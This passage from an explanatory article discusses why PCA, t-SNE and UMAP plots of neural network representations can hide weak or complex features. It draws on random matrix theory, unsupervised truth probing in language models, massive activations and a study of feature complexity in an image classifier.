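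A real feature has to stand out from this chance variation. In the standard theory, it does so only if

p(1 − p)d² > σ²√(N/n)

*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) sets out this threshold and credits its discovery to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Above the threshold, the feature produces an eigenvalue separate from those of the noise. Below it, the corresponding eigenvalue sits at the edge of the noise eigenvalues and carries no information about the feature. The component's direction is also almost at right angles to the feature's true direction, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes for the case of a single signal.

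The same condition gives a minimum number of inputs, which *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) puts at N times the square of the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. For the hard feature in the illustration, the signal variance is 100 times the noise variance, so the minimum is far below one and the number of inputs is not a limitation.

In a wide layer, PCA needs many more inputs to find a rare feature than a common one. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and a feature's difference vector is six times as long as the standard deviation of the noise, which is long enough to tell the two classes apart almost without error. If half of the inputs have the feature, PCA needs about 51 inputs to reach the threshold. If only 1% have it, PCA needs about 32,000. The rare feature also falls to a later component.

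Just above the threshold, the component still points largely in the wrong direction. The theory also gives the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated component and the true one:

(1 − Nσ⁴/(nβ²)) / (1 + Nσ²/(nβ))

where β is the feature's variance, p(1 − p)d². *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits versions of this formula to Johnstone and Lu, to Nadler and to Paul. For a feature with the same variance as the noise, twice the minimum number of inputs gives an angle of about 55 degrees, and ten times the minimum brings it down to about 25. The larger the angle, the closer together the two classes appear on the plot.

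These formulas assume bell-shaped data, even noise, and large numbers of both inputs and units, so they are only a rough guide for real representations. They also describe a problem that more data can solve. Sakuma and Valeau note that the threshold disappears as the number of inputs grows much larger than the number of dimensions. Extra inputs make the estimate of each component more accurate, but they don't change which features have the most variance. With four easy features, the hard feature in the illustration would still be on PC 5 after a million inputs.

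## Plotting with t-SNE

t-SNE works from the distances between points rather than from directions of high variance. A feature that accounts for little variance can therefore still appear in the plot, as long as inputs with the same value of the feature are closer to one another than to other inputs.

### From distances to positions

t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. For each input i, it divides a total probability of 1 among all the other inputs and gives larger shares to nearer ones. As van der Maaten and Hinton define it, the share of input j is

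p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the representation of input i, and the sum runs over every input k except i itself. The shares fall off along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of width σᵢ. If σᵢ is small, a few of the nearest inputs receive almost all the probability. If it is large, the probability spreads over many.

The researcher chooses the perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ that produces it for each input. The perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the input's shares, −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). An input that divides its probability equally among 50 others has a perplexity of 50, so perplexity can be read as an effective number of neighbours. Since every input has the same perplexity, σᵢ is small where points are dense and large where they are sparse.

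The shares are not symmetric, because j can be among the nearest neighbours of i when i is not among those of j. t-SNE therefore combines the two shares into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of inputs. This also gives every input some influence on the plot, even one far from all the others.

The positions on the page have their own measure of similarity:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

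Here yᵢ is the position of input i in the plot, and the sum runs over all pairs of different inputs. An earlier version of the method also used a Gaussian curve for similarities in the plot, which gave two points 2.1 units apart a hundredth of the maximum similarity. The new curve has a much heavier tail, so points must be 9.9 units apart to have that similarity. For a millionth of the maximum, the distances are 3.7 units with the Gaussian and 1,000 with the new curve. t-SNE therefore draws moderate distances in the original space as much larger ones in the plot.

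Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve because a two-dimensional plot has much less room than a high-dimensional space. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional sphere multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by only four. A plot that shows small distances accurately therefore does not have enough room for all the points at moderate distances. In the earlier method, many weak attractions between these points pulled them together in the middle of the plot and closed the gaps between clusters.

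Finally, t-SNE moves the points to make the q's match the p's as closely as it can. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This measure penalises separating neighbours more than it penalises putting points close together when they are distant in the original data. Suppose that two close neighbours have p = 0.01 and the plot puts them far apart, with q = 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the pair adds 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046, to C. If two distant points have p = 0.0001 and the plot puts them side by side, with q = 0.01, the pair adds −0.0005. Putting distant points together still raises C indirectly, because the q's must add up to 1 and a higher q for these pairs leaves less for real neighbours. But this effect is small, so when the plot runs out of space, t-SNE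 mostly keeps neighbours together and lets some distant points end up close to each other.

### How a small gap can split a cluster

In the illustration from the previous section, each easy feature moves the representation by 6 units and the hard feature moves it by 2, with a noise variance of 0.01 in each of 64 dimensions. If two inputs have the same value of every feature, their representations differ only by noise, so the expected squared distance between them is 2 × 64 × 0.01 = 1.28. This distance rises to 4 + 1.28 = 5.28 if the inputs differ only in the hard feature, and to 36 + 1.28 = 37.28 if they differ only in one easy feature.

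Suppose we plot 1,024 inputs with one easy feature and the hard one, and every combination is equally common. The inputs form four clusters of 256, so each input has 255 possible neighbours in its own cluster, more than enough for a perplexity of 50. The search narrows σᵢ until most of the probability falls on the closest few dozen of them, at a σᵢ² of about 0.045.

At that width, t-SNE gives an input at the typical distance across the hard feature less than 10⁻¹⁸ times the probability it gives one at the typical distance within the cluster. There is almost no attraction between the odd and even clusters, so they should appear as separate clumps.

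Even a much smaller gap would be enough. If the hard feature's difference vector had a length of 1, the expected squared distance across the gap would be only 2.28, and the feature would contribute a thirty-sixth as much variance as the easy one. More than 99.9% of each input's neighbour probability would still be within its own cluster.

However, the plot would not show how much larger the easy feature's effect is. The probabilities for pairs of points that differ in either feature are so close to zero that they affect the layout in practically the same way. An odd clump could easily lie closer to a clump with the other value of the easy feature than to the even clump that shares its value.

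### When a cluster has too few neighbours

Each additional easy feature divides the same 1,024 inputs into twice as many clusters, each half the size. The table shows the effect at a perplexity of 50.

| Easy features | Clusters | Inputs in each cluster | Neighbour probability across the hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 | less than 0.001% |
| 2 | 8 | 128 | less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | less than 0.001% |
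| 4 | 32 | 32 | about 18% |

With four easy features, an input has 31 others in its own cluster. Even if all the probability were divided equally among them, the perplexity would be only 31. σᵢ therefore has to grow until inputs outside the cluster receive some of the probability, and the nearest of these are the 32 that differ only in the hard feature. If we treat every squared distance as equal to its expected value, σᵢ² is about 1.3. The input's own cluster then gets 82% of the probability, and nearly all the rest goes to those 32.

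t-SNE would therefore pull each odd cluster towards the even cluster with the same easy features, while the 16 combinations of easy features stayed apart. This is a model of the effect based on invented numbers, and Lampinen and colleagues did not report it as a finding.

The model also doesn't imply that the two clusters would merge completely. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each, at a perplexity of 40. Each photograph had only nine others of the same person, so many of its effective neighbours had to show other people. t-SNE still grouped the photographs by person much better than the other methods did. Some people's photographs formed two clumps, usually because the head position, expression or glasses differed.

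Their plot of 20 objects, each photographed from 72 angles, separated the objects less clearly. Four of the objects were toy cars that looked very similar when photographed from the same angle. t-SNE aligned the four sets of photographs by angle and did not keep the cars clearly apart. The network's hard feature could disappear in a similar way if inputs that differ only in that feature are close enough together.

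Plotting more inputs can help with t-SNE, unlike with PCA. With 4,096 inputs, each of the 32 clusters would have 128 members, and a perplexity of 50 would no longer reach beyond a single cluster. Lowering the perplexity to 30 would have much the same effect on the original 1,024 inputs, because more than 99% of the probability would stay within each cluster.

### The experiment with one to four easy features

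Lampinen and colleagues also made t-SNE plots of the networks whose principal components they had plotted, using the same colours and marker shapes. When the network had learned only a few easy features, the points formed clear clumps by both the easy features and the hard one. The hard feature was noticeably easier to see in these plots than in plots of the first few principal components.

The hard feature became less visible as the number of easy features grew. With four easy features, the researchers thought that without the marker shapes it would be difficult to recognise that the hard feature separated most of the clumps. The easy features still formed very clear clumps.

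This was a judgement by eye. The paper doesn't give the perplexity, the starting positions, or a score for how well the odd and even sums separate in the plots. The clean split also disappears at four easy features in the model above, but this depends on the assumed perplexity and number of inputs, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

A score would help show whether odd and even sums overlap in the plot or form separate clumps that a reader can't identify. A feature with its own component separates all the points in the same direction in a PCA plot, but in a t-SNE plot it may double the number of clumps, with each pair split in a different direction. A reader who sees 32 unlabeled clumps can't tell which contain odd sums.

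Van der Maaten and Hinton measured how well a plot of handwritten digits preserved the digit labels. They used a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour, and tested it on images left out of the training data. Its error rate was 5.13% using the images' positions in the plot and 5.75% using all 784 pixels. If a classifier of this kind could tell odd from even sums in the plot with four easy features, the plot would still contain that feature, even though a reader couldn't find it by looking.

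The same uncertainty affects plots of larger networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) used t-SNE to plot how networks represented 6,874 images in which the parts of a natural scene together form an abstract shape. Only networks trained on images that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, much as an infant's vision does, clearly grouped the 6,874 images by shape. Three networks trained by other methods grouped them mainly by scene.

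The networks' accuracy was consistent with the plots. A standard network named the shape in 8.71% of cases, compared with 36.21% for the best of the newly trained ones. But the images combine 16 shapes with 11 scenes, so there are only about 39 for each combination. If the plots used all the images and a perplexity of 40 or more, each image's neighbours had to include images with a different shape or scene. Most of these would have come from whichever group was closer, the images with the same shape or those with the same scene, so the standard network could have represented shape even if the plot didn't show it.

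### Perplexity, starting positions and prior PCA

A lower perplexity can reveal small clusters, but it can also create false ones, because it shrinks σᵢ and so gives chance differences in distance within a cluster more influence on the layout. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a tutorial on gene data, warns that the number of clusters in a t-SNE plot can vary greatly with the perplexity. The size of the smallest cluster is usually unknown, so a researcher can't just choose a perplexity below it, but can make several plots with different settings.

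A very high perplexity removes all structure from the plot. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves that if the perplexity is at least n − 1, the best possible plot puts every point in the same place. At that setting, each input gives equal probability to all the others, so every pair has the same p. The plot matches this perfectly only if every pair also has the same q, which requires all the distances on the page to be equal. In two dimensions, more than three points can all be the same distance apart only if they coincide.

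The starting positions matter because C has many local minima, arrangements that no small movement of the points can improve. Van der Maaten and Hinton started with all the points in a small random cloud and adjusted them 1,000 times. For the first 50 adjustments they multiplied every p by four, which they call early exaggeration. This draws the points into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another before the layout settles.

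Many programs now start from the first two principal components instead, which makes the result more repeatable. But in the illustration with two or more easy features, this initial layout reflects only the easy features, so odd and even sums start on top of one another. t-SNE can still separate them. It is reasonable to run the program several times and keep the plot with the lowest C, but a low C means only that most of the neighbour probabilities match, not that every feature is visible.

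Researchers also often apply PCA before t-SNE, as *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* notes for large datasets. This speeds up the distance calculations and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components in all their experiments, and 50 is another common choice.

Because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, this first step can discard a weak feature before t-SNE begins, even though t-SNE itself does not select directions by variance. If 50 components have more variance than the hard feature in the illustration, reducing the data to 50 components removes the 4 units of squared distance between odd and even sums. Inputs that differ in the hard feature are then no farther apart than inputs that don't, and no choice of perplexity can separate them. The small networks in the experiment would not have this problem, because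 the hard feature was always among the first six components. The risk is greater in a language model with thousands of dimensions.

### Exaggerated clusters and lost structure

The sensitivity that lets t-SNE show a weak feature also makes the clumps a poor guide to how distinct the original clusters are. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) trace this to a property of the formula. If every squared distance increases by c, the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator are multiplied by exp(−c/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same.

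In the illustration, adding 100 to every squared distance raises it from 1.28 to 101.28 for inputs in the same cluster and from 5.28 to 105.28 for inputs with different values of the hard feature. Inputs with different values were about twice as far apart as inputs in the same cluster before the change and are only 2% farther apart after it, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

Bergam and colleagues measure the separation with the silhouette score. For each point, the score is the average distance to points in the nearest other cluster minus the average distance to points in its own cluster, divided by the larger of these two averages. A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and near 0 means they are hardly separated. In the illustration, adding 100 reduces the score from about 0.51 to 0.02.

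Researchers have proved that for any dataset with clusters, there is another with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They constructed such a dataset from measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker than those in the original data, but its plot was almost indistinguishable.

This property can also make t-SNE better than PCA for finding a weak feature. Noise in many dimensions adds a similar amount to all the squared distances, and this increase has little effect on t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues sampled two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became almost equal, but the plots still showed two clumps.

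Small changes in the data can also produce very different plots. The researchers took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by about 1% or less, and t-SNE's arrangement of the points varied greatly with the changes. The perplexity explains much of this, because choosing σᵢ to match it means giving some inputs more weight as neighbours even when none is much closer than the others.

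Adding a single point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. In one test, t-SNE showed 400 points in 2,000 dimensions as two clear clumps until the researchers added a point at the average of all of them. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the average is about half its squared distance to another point. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE drew everything around it. A PCA plot still showed the two groups.

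In a test on 2,225 news articles, adding 220 such points halved the plot's silhouette score for the articles' five topics. The researchers deliberately chose the points and the changes in distance, so these results show how t-SNE can fail but not how often it does.

t-SNE can also hide unusual inputs. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a t-SNE plot with many points, the gap between an isolated point and the rest can't be more than roughly 3.3 times the width of the rest, no matter how large it was originally. In practice the gap was usually far smaller. When they plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. t-SNE could hide a rare feature in a neural network in the same way if too few inputs have it to fill a neighbourhood.

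Li and Mossel's main result is about random points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where most pairs are about the same distance apart. If σᵢ is the same fixed value for every point, the arrangement with the lowest possible C packs nearly all the points into a tiny ball. Enlarging the ball doesn't recover the lost structure, because most points in it lie very close to some point that was far away on the sphere.

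The theorem describes the lowest possible C, but the program usually stops at a local minimum. Li and Mossel suggest that this may be why t-SNE often works. They also discuss a 2018 proof by Arora, Hu and Kothari that t-SNE separates sufficiently tight and distant clusters during early exaggeration. That proof requires an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, but in practice the factor is usually a constant such as 12.

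To compare the two results, Li and Mossel removed a band around the middle of the sphere, leaving two separate halves. Their numerical examples mainly supported the interpretation that t-SNE can separate the halves but lose the structure within each one. A plot could therefore show an easy feature correctly and still mislead readers about finer differences among inputs with the same value of that feature.

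### UMAP and the dispute over two-dimensional plots

The main alternative to t-SNE is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). It connects each point to its k nearest neighbours, weights the connections, and then looks for a layout with similar connections. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and arguably better at preserving large-scale structure, but *qSNE* attributes the differences between the two methods to their settings and approximations. Choosing k raises the same problem as choosing perplexity. In a cluster of 32 inputs, a k of 15 can keep a point's connections within the cluster, but a k of 50 must extend some outside it. In Bergam and colleagues' tests, UMAP also drew clear clumps from data with very weak clusters, and its plots changed greatly after small changes in distance. Adding a single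 point at the average affected UMAP less than it affected t-SNE.

Biologists have argued about whether such plots are worth making. Those who study single cells often reduce measurements of thousands of genes to two dimensions, then look for cell types in the plots. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing so many dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data significantly, and that the plots are counter-productive for exploring the data. They recommend choosing a projection to test a particular hypothesis instead.

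In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures of a plot's quality. The title refers to Chari and Pachter's claim that the plots are as arbitrary as one that forces the data into the shape of an elephant. Lause and colleagues agree that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but argue that a plot can still be useful if it preserves neighbourhoods and keeps known classes together, and that plots of single cells provide relevant biological information by these measures.

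The reply convincingly defends plots that show known cell types, but preserving neighbourhoods also has limits. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 result by the same three researchers that any method of plotting data in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all possible datasets. Real datasets are not chosen at random from all possible ones, so a particular plot may do much better. Such plots remain common, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* calls t-SNE and UMAP central tools in biology, but lists faults including exaggerated clusters, missing differences in density and false paths between groups.

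For neural networks, measuring how well a plot separates known classes doesn't solve the problem of hidden features. In the illustration with four easy features, a plot could separate all 16 combinations of those features, and so get a perfect score for those classes, while completely mixing odd and even sums. A researcher could detect the missing feature this way only if they already had labels for odd and even sums.

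## What fills the plot in language and vision models

Even without a full list of the features in a large language or vision model, researchers can look for a particular feature among the leading components, or add a feature of their own and see what it displaces. They can also measure how much variance the first component accounts for and work out where that variance comes from. In several language models, most of the first component's variance has little to do with what the text is about.

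### Truth in paired statements

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the correct answers to yes-no questions from a language model's representations without labels. They turned each question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No" (or another pair of answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews). For each text, they recorded the representation of the last token, usually in the model's last layer. They subtracted the average "Yes" representation from each "Yes" representation, and did the same for "No". They then took the difference within each pair and, in one version of the method, applied PCA to these differences. They predicted the answer to each question from the sign of its pair's score on PC 1.

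The pairing removes much of what would otherwise fill the plot. Suppose that a question contributes the same vector g to both of its texts, that each ending contributes a vector of its own, and that correct texts differ from incorrect ones by the difference vector δ. If "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, subtracting the two averages removes the endings and leaves

"Yes" text: (g − ḡ) ± δ/2
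"No" text: (g − ḡ) ∓ δ/2

where ḡ is the average of g over all questions. The upper signs apply when "Yes" is correct. The difference between the two texts is then δ or −δ, and everything the question contributed has cancelled, however much variance it had. Real representations don't add up this neatly. But the calculation shows how truth can come first among the differences even if it would come far down the list in a plot of ordinary text.

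Burns and colleagues tested six models of the time on ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging sentiment, topic and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, PC 1 of the differences gave the right answer 70.1% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time. The researchers' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reached 71.2%. It trains a linear probe to give the two texts in a pair probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 50:50. (The scores for CCS and PC 1 can't fall below 50%, because the researchers tried both ways of matching the two sides to the two answers and kept the better one.)

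One study of six models concluded that truth often lies along a high-variance direction of the differences between representations. The average results support this, but the first principal component did not hold all the information. In GPT-J, classifying answers by this component alone was correct 60.8% of the time, while a classifier trained with labels on the same representations reached 78.1%.

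A year later, Marks and Tegmark's plots separated true statements from false ones without any pairing. But their statements about cities all followed one template, so little varied apart from the city, the country and whether the statement was true. Ordinary text varies in more ways that could obscure the difference between true and false statements.

### A random word in the prompt

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, suspected that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth. They gave IMDb film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and took its representations from layer 30 of 80. As before, each review appeared in two prompts, one labelling its sentiment positive and the other negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to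 the end of the rest.

Without the extra words, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well. When the words were added, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. CCS's results depended on the random values its training started from, and in a substantial number of the 50 runs it separated the prompts perfectly by word.

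When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the first three principal components, the points still grouped by sentiment, though less prominently than by the extra word. The PCA classifier dropped to chance because it used only PC 1, which captured the extra word, and that word was unrelated to the sentiment. Such a classifier can miss a feature completely when another feature has only slightly more variance.

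Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so the word's contribution should have cancelled. The word can affect this classifier only by changing how the model represents the label, so that the gap between "positive" and "negative" is different before "Banana" than before "Shed". Let η be half of that change. Each difference is then ±δ ± η, where the first sign depends on the sentiment and the second on the word. When δ and η are at right angles, PC 1 follows the longer of the two. On this account η was longer, even though the word has no bearing on the sentiment.

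Few real datasets contain anything as artificial as "Banana" and "Shed", so the researchers also tried a more natural distraction. They introduced a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added to each prompt that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. In the plot, the points again grouped mainly by her opinion, with subgroups for the sentiment. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions. For that model, the prompt had to repeat her opinion emphatically several times to produce a comparably clear result.

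In another version, the task was to classify texts by topic, and the prompt, which stayed the same throughout, described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on texts about companies, but CCS did fairly well on the other categories.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly by tracking any yes-no property of the questions, not just truth, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe only has to give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can do this for every property, or that training would find such a probe. In practice, the feature a probe learns depends on what is prominent in the representation.

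A single word or a stated opinion is easier to recognise than the sentiment of a whole review, so these results resemble the easy feature's dominance in small networks. But the distractions also came late in the prompt, and each occurred in exactly half of the prompts, the frequency at which a yes-no feature contributes the most variance. The experiments weren't designed to separate these causes, so the distractions may have been prominent for reasons other than simplicity.

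### Massive activations

The first component of a language model's representations may not correspond to any property of the text that a researcher would think to label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the variance along the leading components at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model. They used 65,705 representations from 88 Wikipedia articles. The table gives the results for some of the layers, numbered from 0.

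| Where the representation comes from | Variance on PC 1 | Variance on PC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (the model's input vectors) | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% |

In three untrained copies of the model with random weights, PC 1 accounted for between 3.7% and 5.0% of the variance at every stage. Training therefore caused the variance in the middle layers to concentrate in PC 1.

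Delisle and Tan attribute it to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few units at a few token positions. Earlier researchers had found that these values can be much the same whatever the input, and had connected them to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. When a language model processes a token, each of its attention heads gathers information from the tokens so far, using weights that must add up to 1. A common explanation is that a head with nothing useful to gather needs somewhere harmless to put its weight, often the first token of the text.

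A few such tokens can dominate PCA because variance grows with the square of distance, so they act like a very rare feature with a very large difference vector. In the middle layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about 1.4% of tokens have very large representations, and PC 1 holds 96.9% of the variance. If the gap between these tokens and the rest accounts for all the variance on PC 1, the earlier formula p(1 − p)d² gives a gap about 47 times the typical distance of a token from the average in all the other directions combined.

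A plot of these representations would have a few points far out on one side and the rest crowded into a small spot. Stretching the vertical axis would spread the spot out along PC 2 but reveal little. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the first two components hold 94% of the total variance, but PC 2 accounts for only 11% of the variance that PC 1 leaves over.

The same problem affects other methods that measure success by total variance. Delisle and Tan mainly study sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild each representation from a few learned features. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC 1.

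t-SNE should cope better, because the nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are other ordinary tokens, and moving a few distant points even farther away doesn't change that. The massive tokens would probably form a clump of their own and leave most of the page to the others.

PC 1 measures little besides the length of a representation in these models. At the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, a larger model in the same family, a token's position along PC 1 correlates with the length of its representation at more than 0.999. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers on representations averaged over each text, to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion in four datasets. The average accuracy was 83.9% both with the full representation and after they removed PC 1. With PC 1 alone it was 38.7%, about the same as guessing.

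Both models still depend on this direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's value on PC 1 with the overall average, GPT-2's cross-entropy, a measure of next-token prediction error, rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to a random direction changed each model's error by only about 0.01. But when they gave each token the average value for its position in the text, GPT-2's error returned almost to normal. GPT-2 depends on the right value at each position, but that value carries almost no information about the particular text. Qwen's error recovered only partly, to 4.44.

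A researcher who saw PC 1 cleanly separate the points in the middle of GPT-2 would be looking at part of the mechanism that directs attention, rather than a simple feature of the task. In the small networks, by contrast, the feature that filled the plot was one of the network's outputs.

### Choosing the tokens

How much massive activations distort a plot depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC 1 for several models without the first token position, using activations from each model's middle layer and passages of up to 128 tokens.

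| Model | Variance on PC 1, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, leaving out one token per passage solves the problem. In Gemma, also leaving out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, reduced PC 1's share of the variance to 14.9%. Neither step made much difference in the Pythia models or Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations.

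The fix for Llama also depends on the opening marker that the model normally receives before the first word. Without that marker, PC 1 still held 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, PC 1's share of the variance fell from 88% with passages of 128 tokens to 33% with passages of 2,049, probably because massive tokens make up a smaller part of longer passages.

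Many plots use only one token from each input, as Marks and Tegmark's did with the final punctuation mark. If none of these tokens has massive activations, or all of them have similar ones, the distortion mostly disappears. It could return if only some inputs have massive activations at the chosen position, and the plot would then split into groups unrelated to the labels.

When each text is represented by the average over all its tokens, one massive token contributes more to the average of a short text than to that of a long one, so PC 1 may order texts by length.

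Vision models can have the same problem. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and computes a representation for each. In the version that Delisle and Tan tested, PC 1 held 96.2% of the variance across patches. Earlier researchers had found that such models store intermediate results in some background patches, which gives those patches very large representations. Some versions of DINOv2 have extra tokens, called registers, to store these results instead. In one of those versions, PC 1 held only 4.0% of the variance.

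### Simple and complex features in an image classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) compared simple features with complex ones across a whole model, which none of the studies above does. They used a ResNet50 that they had trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Lampinen and Hermann were among the co-authors.

The researchers had no list of the network's features, so they extracted one. They looked for 10,000 directions in the network's second-to-last layer that could be added together, in different amounts for each image, to reproduce the layer's activations. Each direction represents a feature, and the amount of it needed for an image is the feature's value for that image. There are about five times as many directions as units in the layer, so they can't all be at right angles to one another.

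Fel and colleagues then measured how early in the network each feature becomes available. At each of n layers, they calculated how much better a linear probe could predict the feature's value if it had access to that layer's activations. They call this improvement the V-information, I(ℓ) for layer ℓ. A feature's complexity is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(ℓ)

where the sum runs over the layers. A feature that a probe can read from the first layers onward has a low K, and one that becomes readable only near the end has a high K. The measure is close in spirit to the definition of an easy feature in the small networks. It can overstate complexity, as the researchers acknowledge, if a layer holds the information in a form that a linear probe can't use.

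Researchers sorted the features into 150 groups and examined 30 to see what they looked like. The simple ones included lines, watermarks and colours such as those of grass and sky. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

Complex features generally appeared later in training. Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could read the finished network's features from the second-to-last layer after each of the 90 passes through the training data. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became readable was close to 0.5. This supports the view that large networks learn simple features first, but with many exceptions. If the relationship is roughly linear, complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variance in timing.

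The finished network also relied more on simple features. The researchers measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to the network's score for a class. After the first pass through the data, importance had no clear relationship with complexity, but by the end of training, the more complex features were generally less important. The researchers also extracted a new set of features after each pass and found that the most important 1% became simpler as training went on. The network seemed to shift the computation of these features to earlier layers.

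The hard feature in the basic network was essential to one output but explained little variance. So although simple features are important in this network, they may not dominate a plot of it.

The task also differed, because each feature in the small networks had its own output, while a network that classifies photographs can often recognise an object in several ways. If grass and sky are enough to identify an animal's class, the network has less need to detect its ears. A complex feature missing from a plot of such a network may really be less important to the output, but this is a tendency across thousands of features and is only weak evidence about any one of them.

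### From a few features to thousands

The prediction by Lampinen and colleagues that easier features will hide complex ones in networks with hundreds of features depends partly on how little two dimensions can show. The measurements in large models clearly support that part. Delisle and Tan removed PC 1 from the representations of nine language models and kept the next 64 components. Between 34% and 74% of the remaining variance was still missing. (The 10,000 features in the ResNet50 are weaker evidence, because Fel and colleagues chose that number themselves.)

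There is also good evidence that the leading principal components of a large model's representations may not show the feature a researcher is looking for. In Chinchilla, PC 1 reflected an irrelevant word instead of sentiment, and in the middle layers of GPT-2, massive activations dominate PC 1. But sentiment was still visible within Chinchilla's first three components, and researchers can remove the effect of massive activations in some models by leaving out a few tokens. Neither case demonstrates that many ordinary simple features together hide a complex one.

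That claim requires simple features to have more variance than complex ones in large models, which none of these studies measured. The closest evidence is from Fel and colleagues, who found that a network trained on real photographs learned features in a similar order to the small networks, where learning order was one cause of the gap between easy and hard features. However, their network is a ResNet, and ResNets were the main exception to the simplicity pattern in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Fel and colleagues also found that skip connections carry simple features to the end of the network almost unchanged, which seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that these connections favour features spread over a large area. Both could be true, since a feature can reach the last layer intact and still have little variance there.

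A direct test would calculate the variance that each of the 10,000 features explains and compare it with the feature's complexity. The features overlap, so the test would need a way to divide the variance they share. It would also be biased towards prominent features, because Fel and colleagues chose their directions to reproduce the layer's activations as closely as possible, and a feature with very little variance hardly affects the match. The features that a plot is most likely to hide are therefore also the most likely to be missing from the 10,000.

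## Bringing a hidden feature into view

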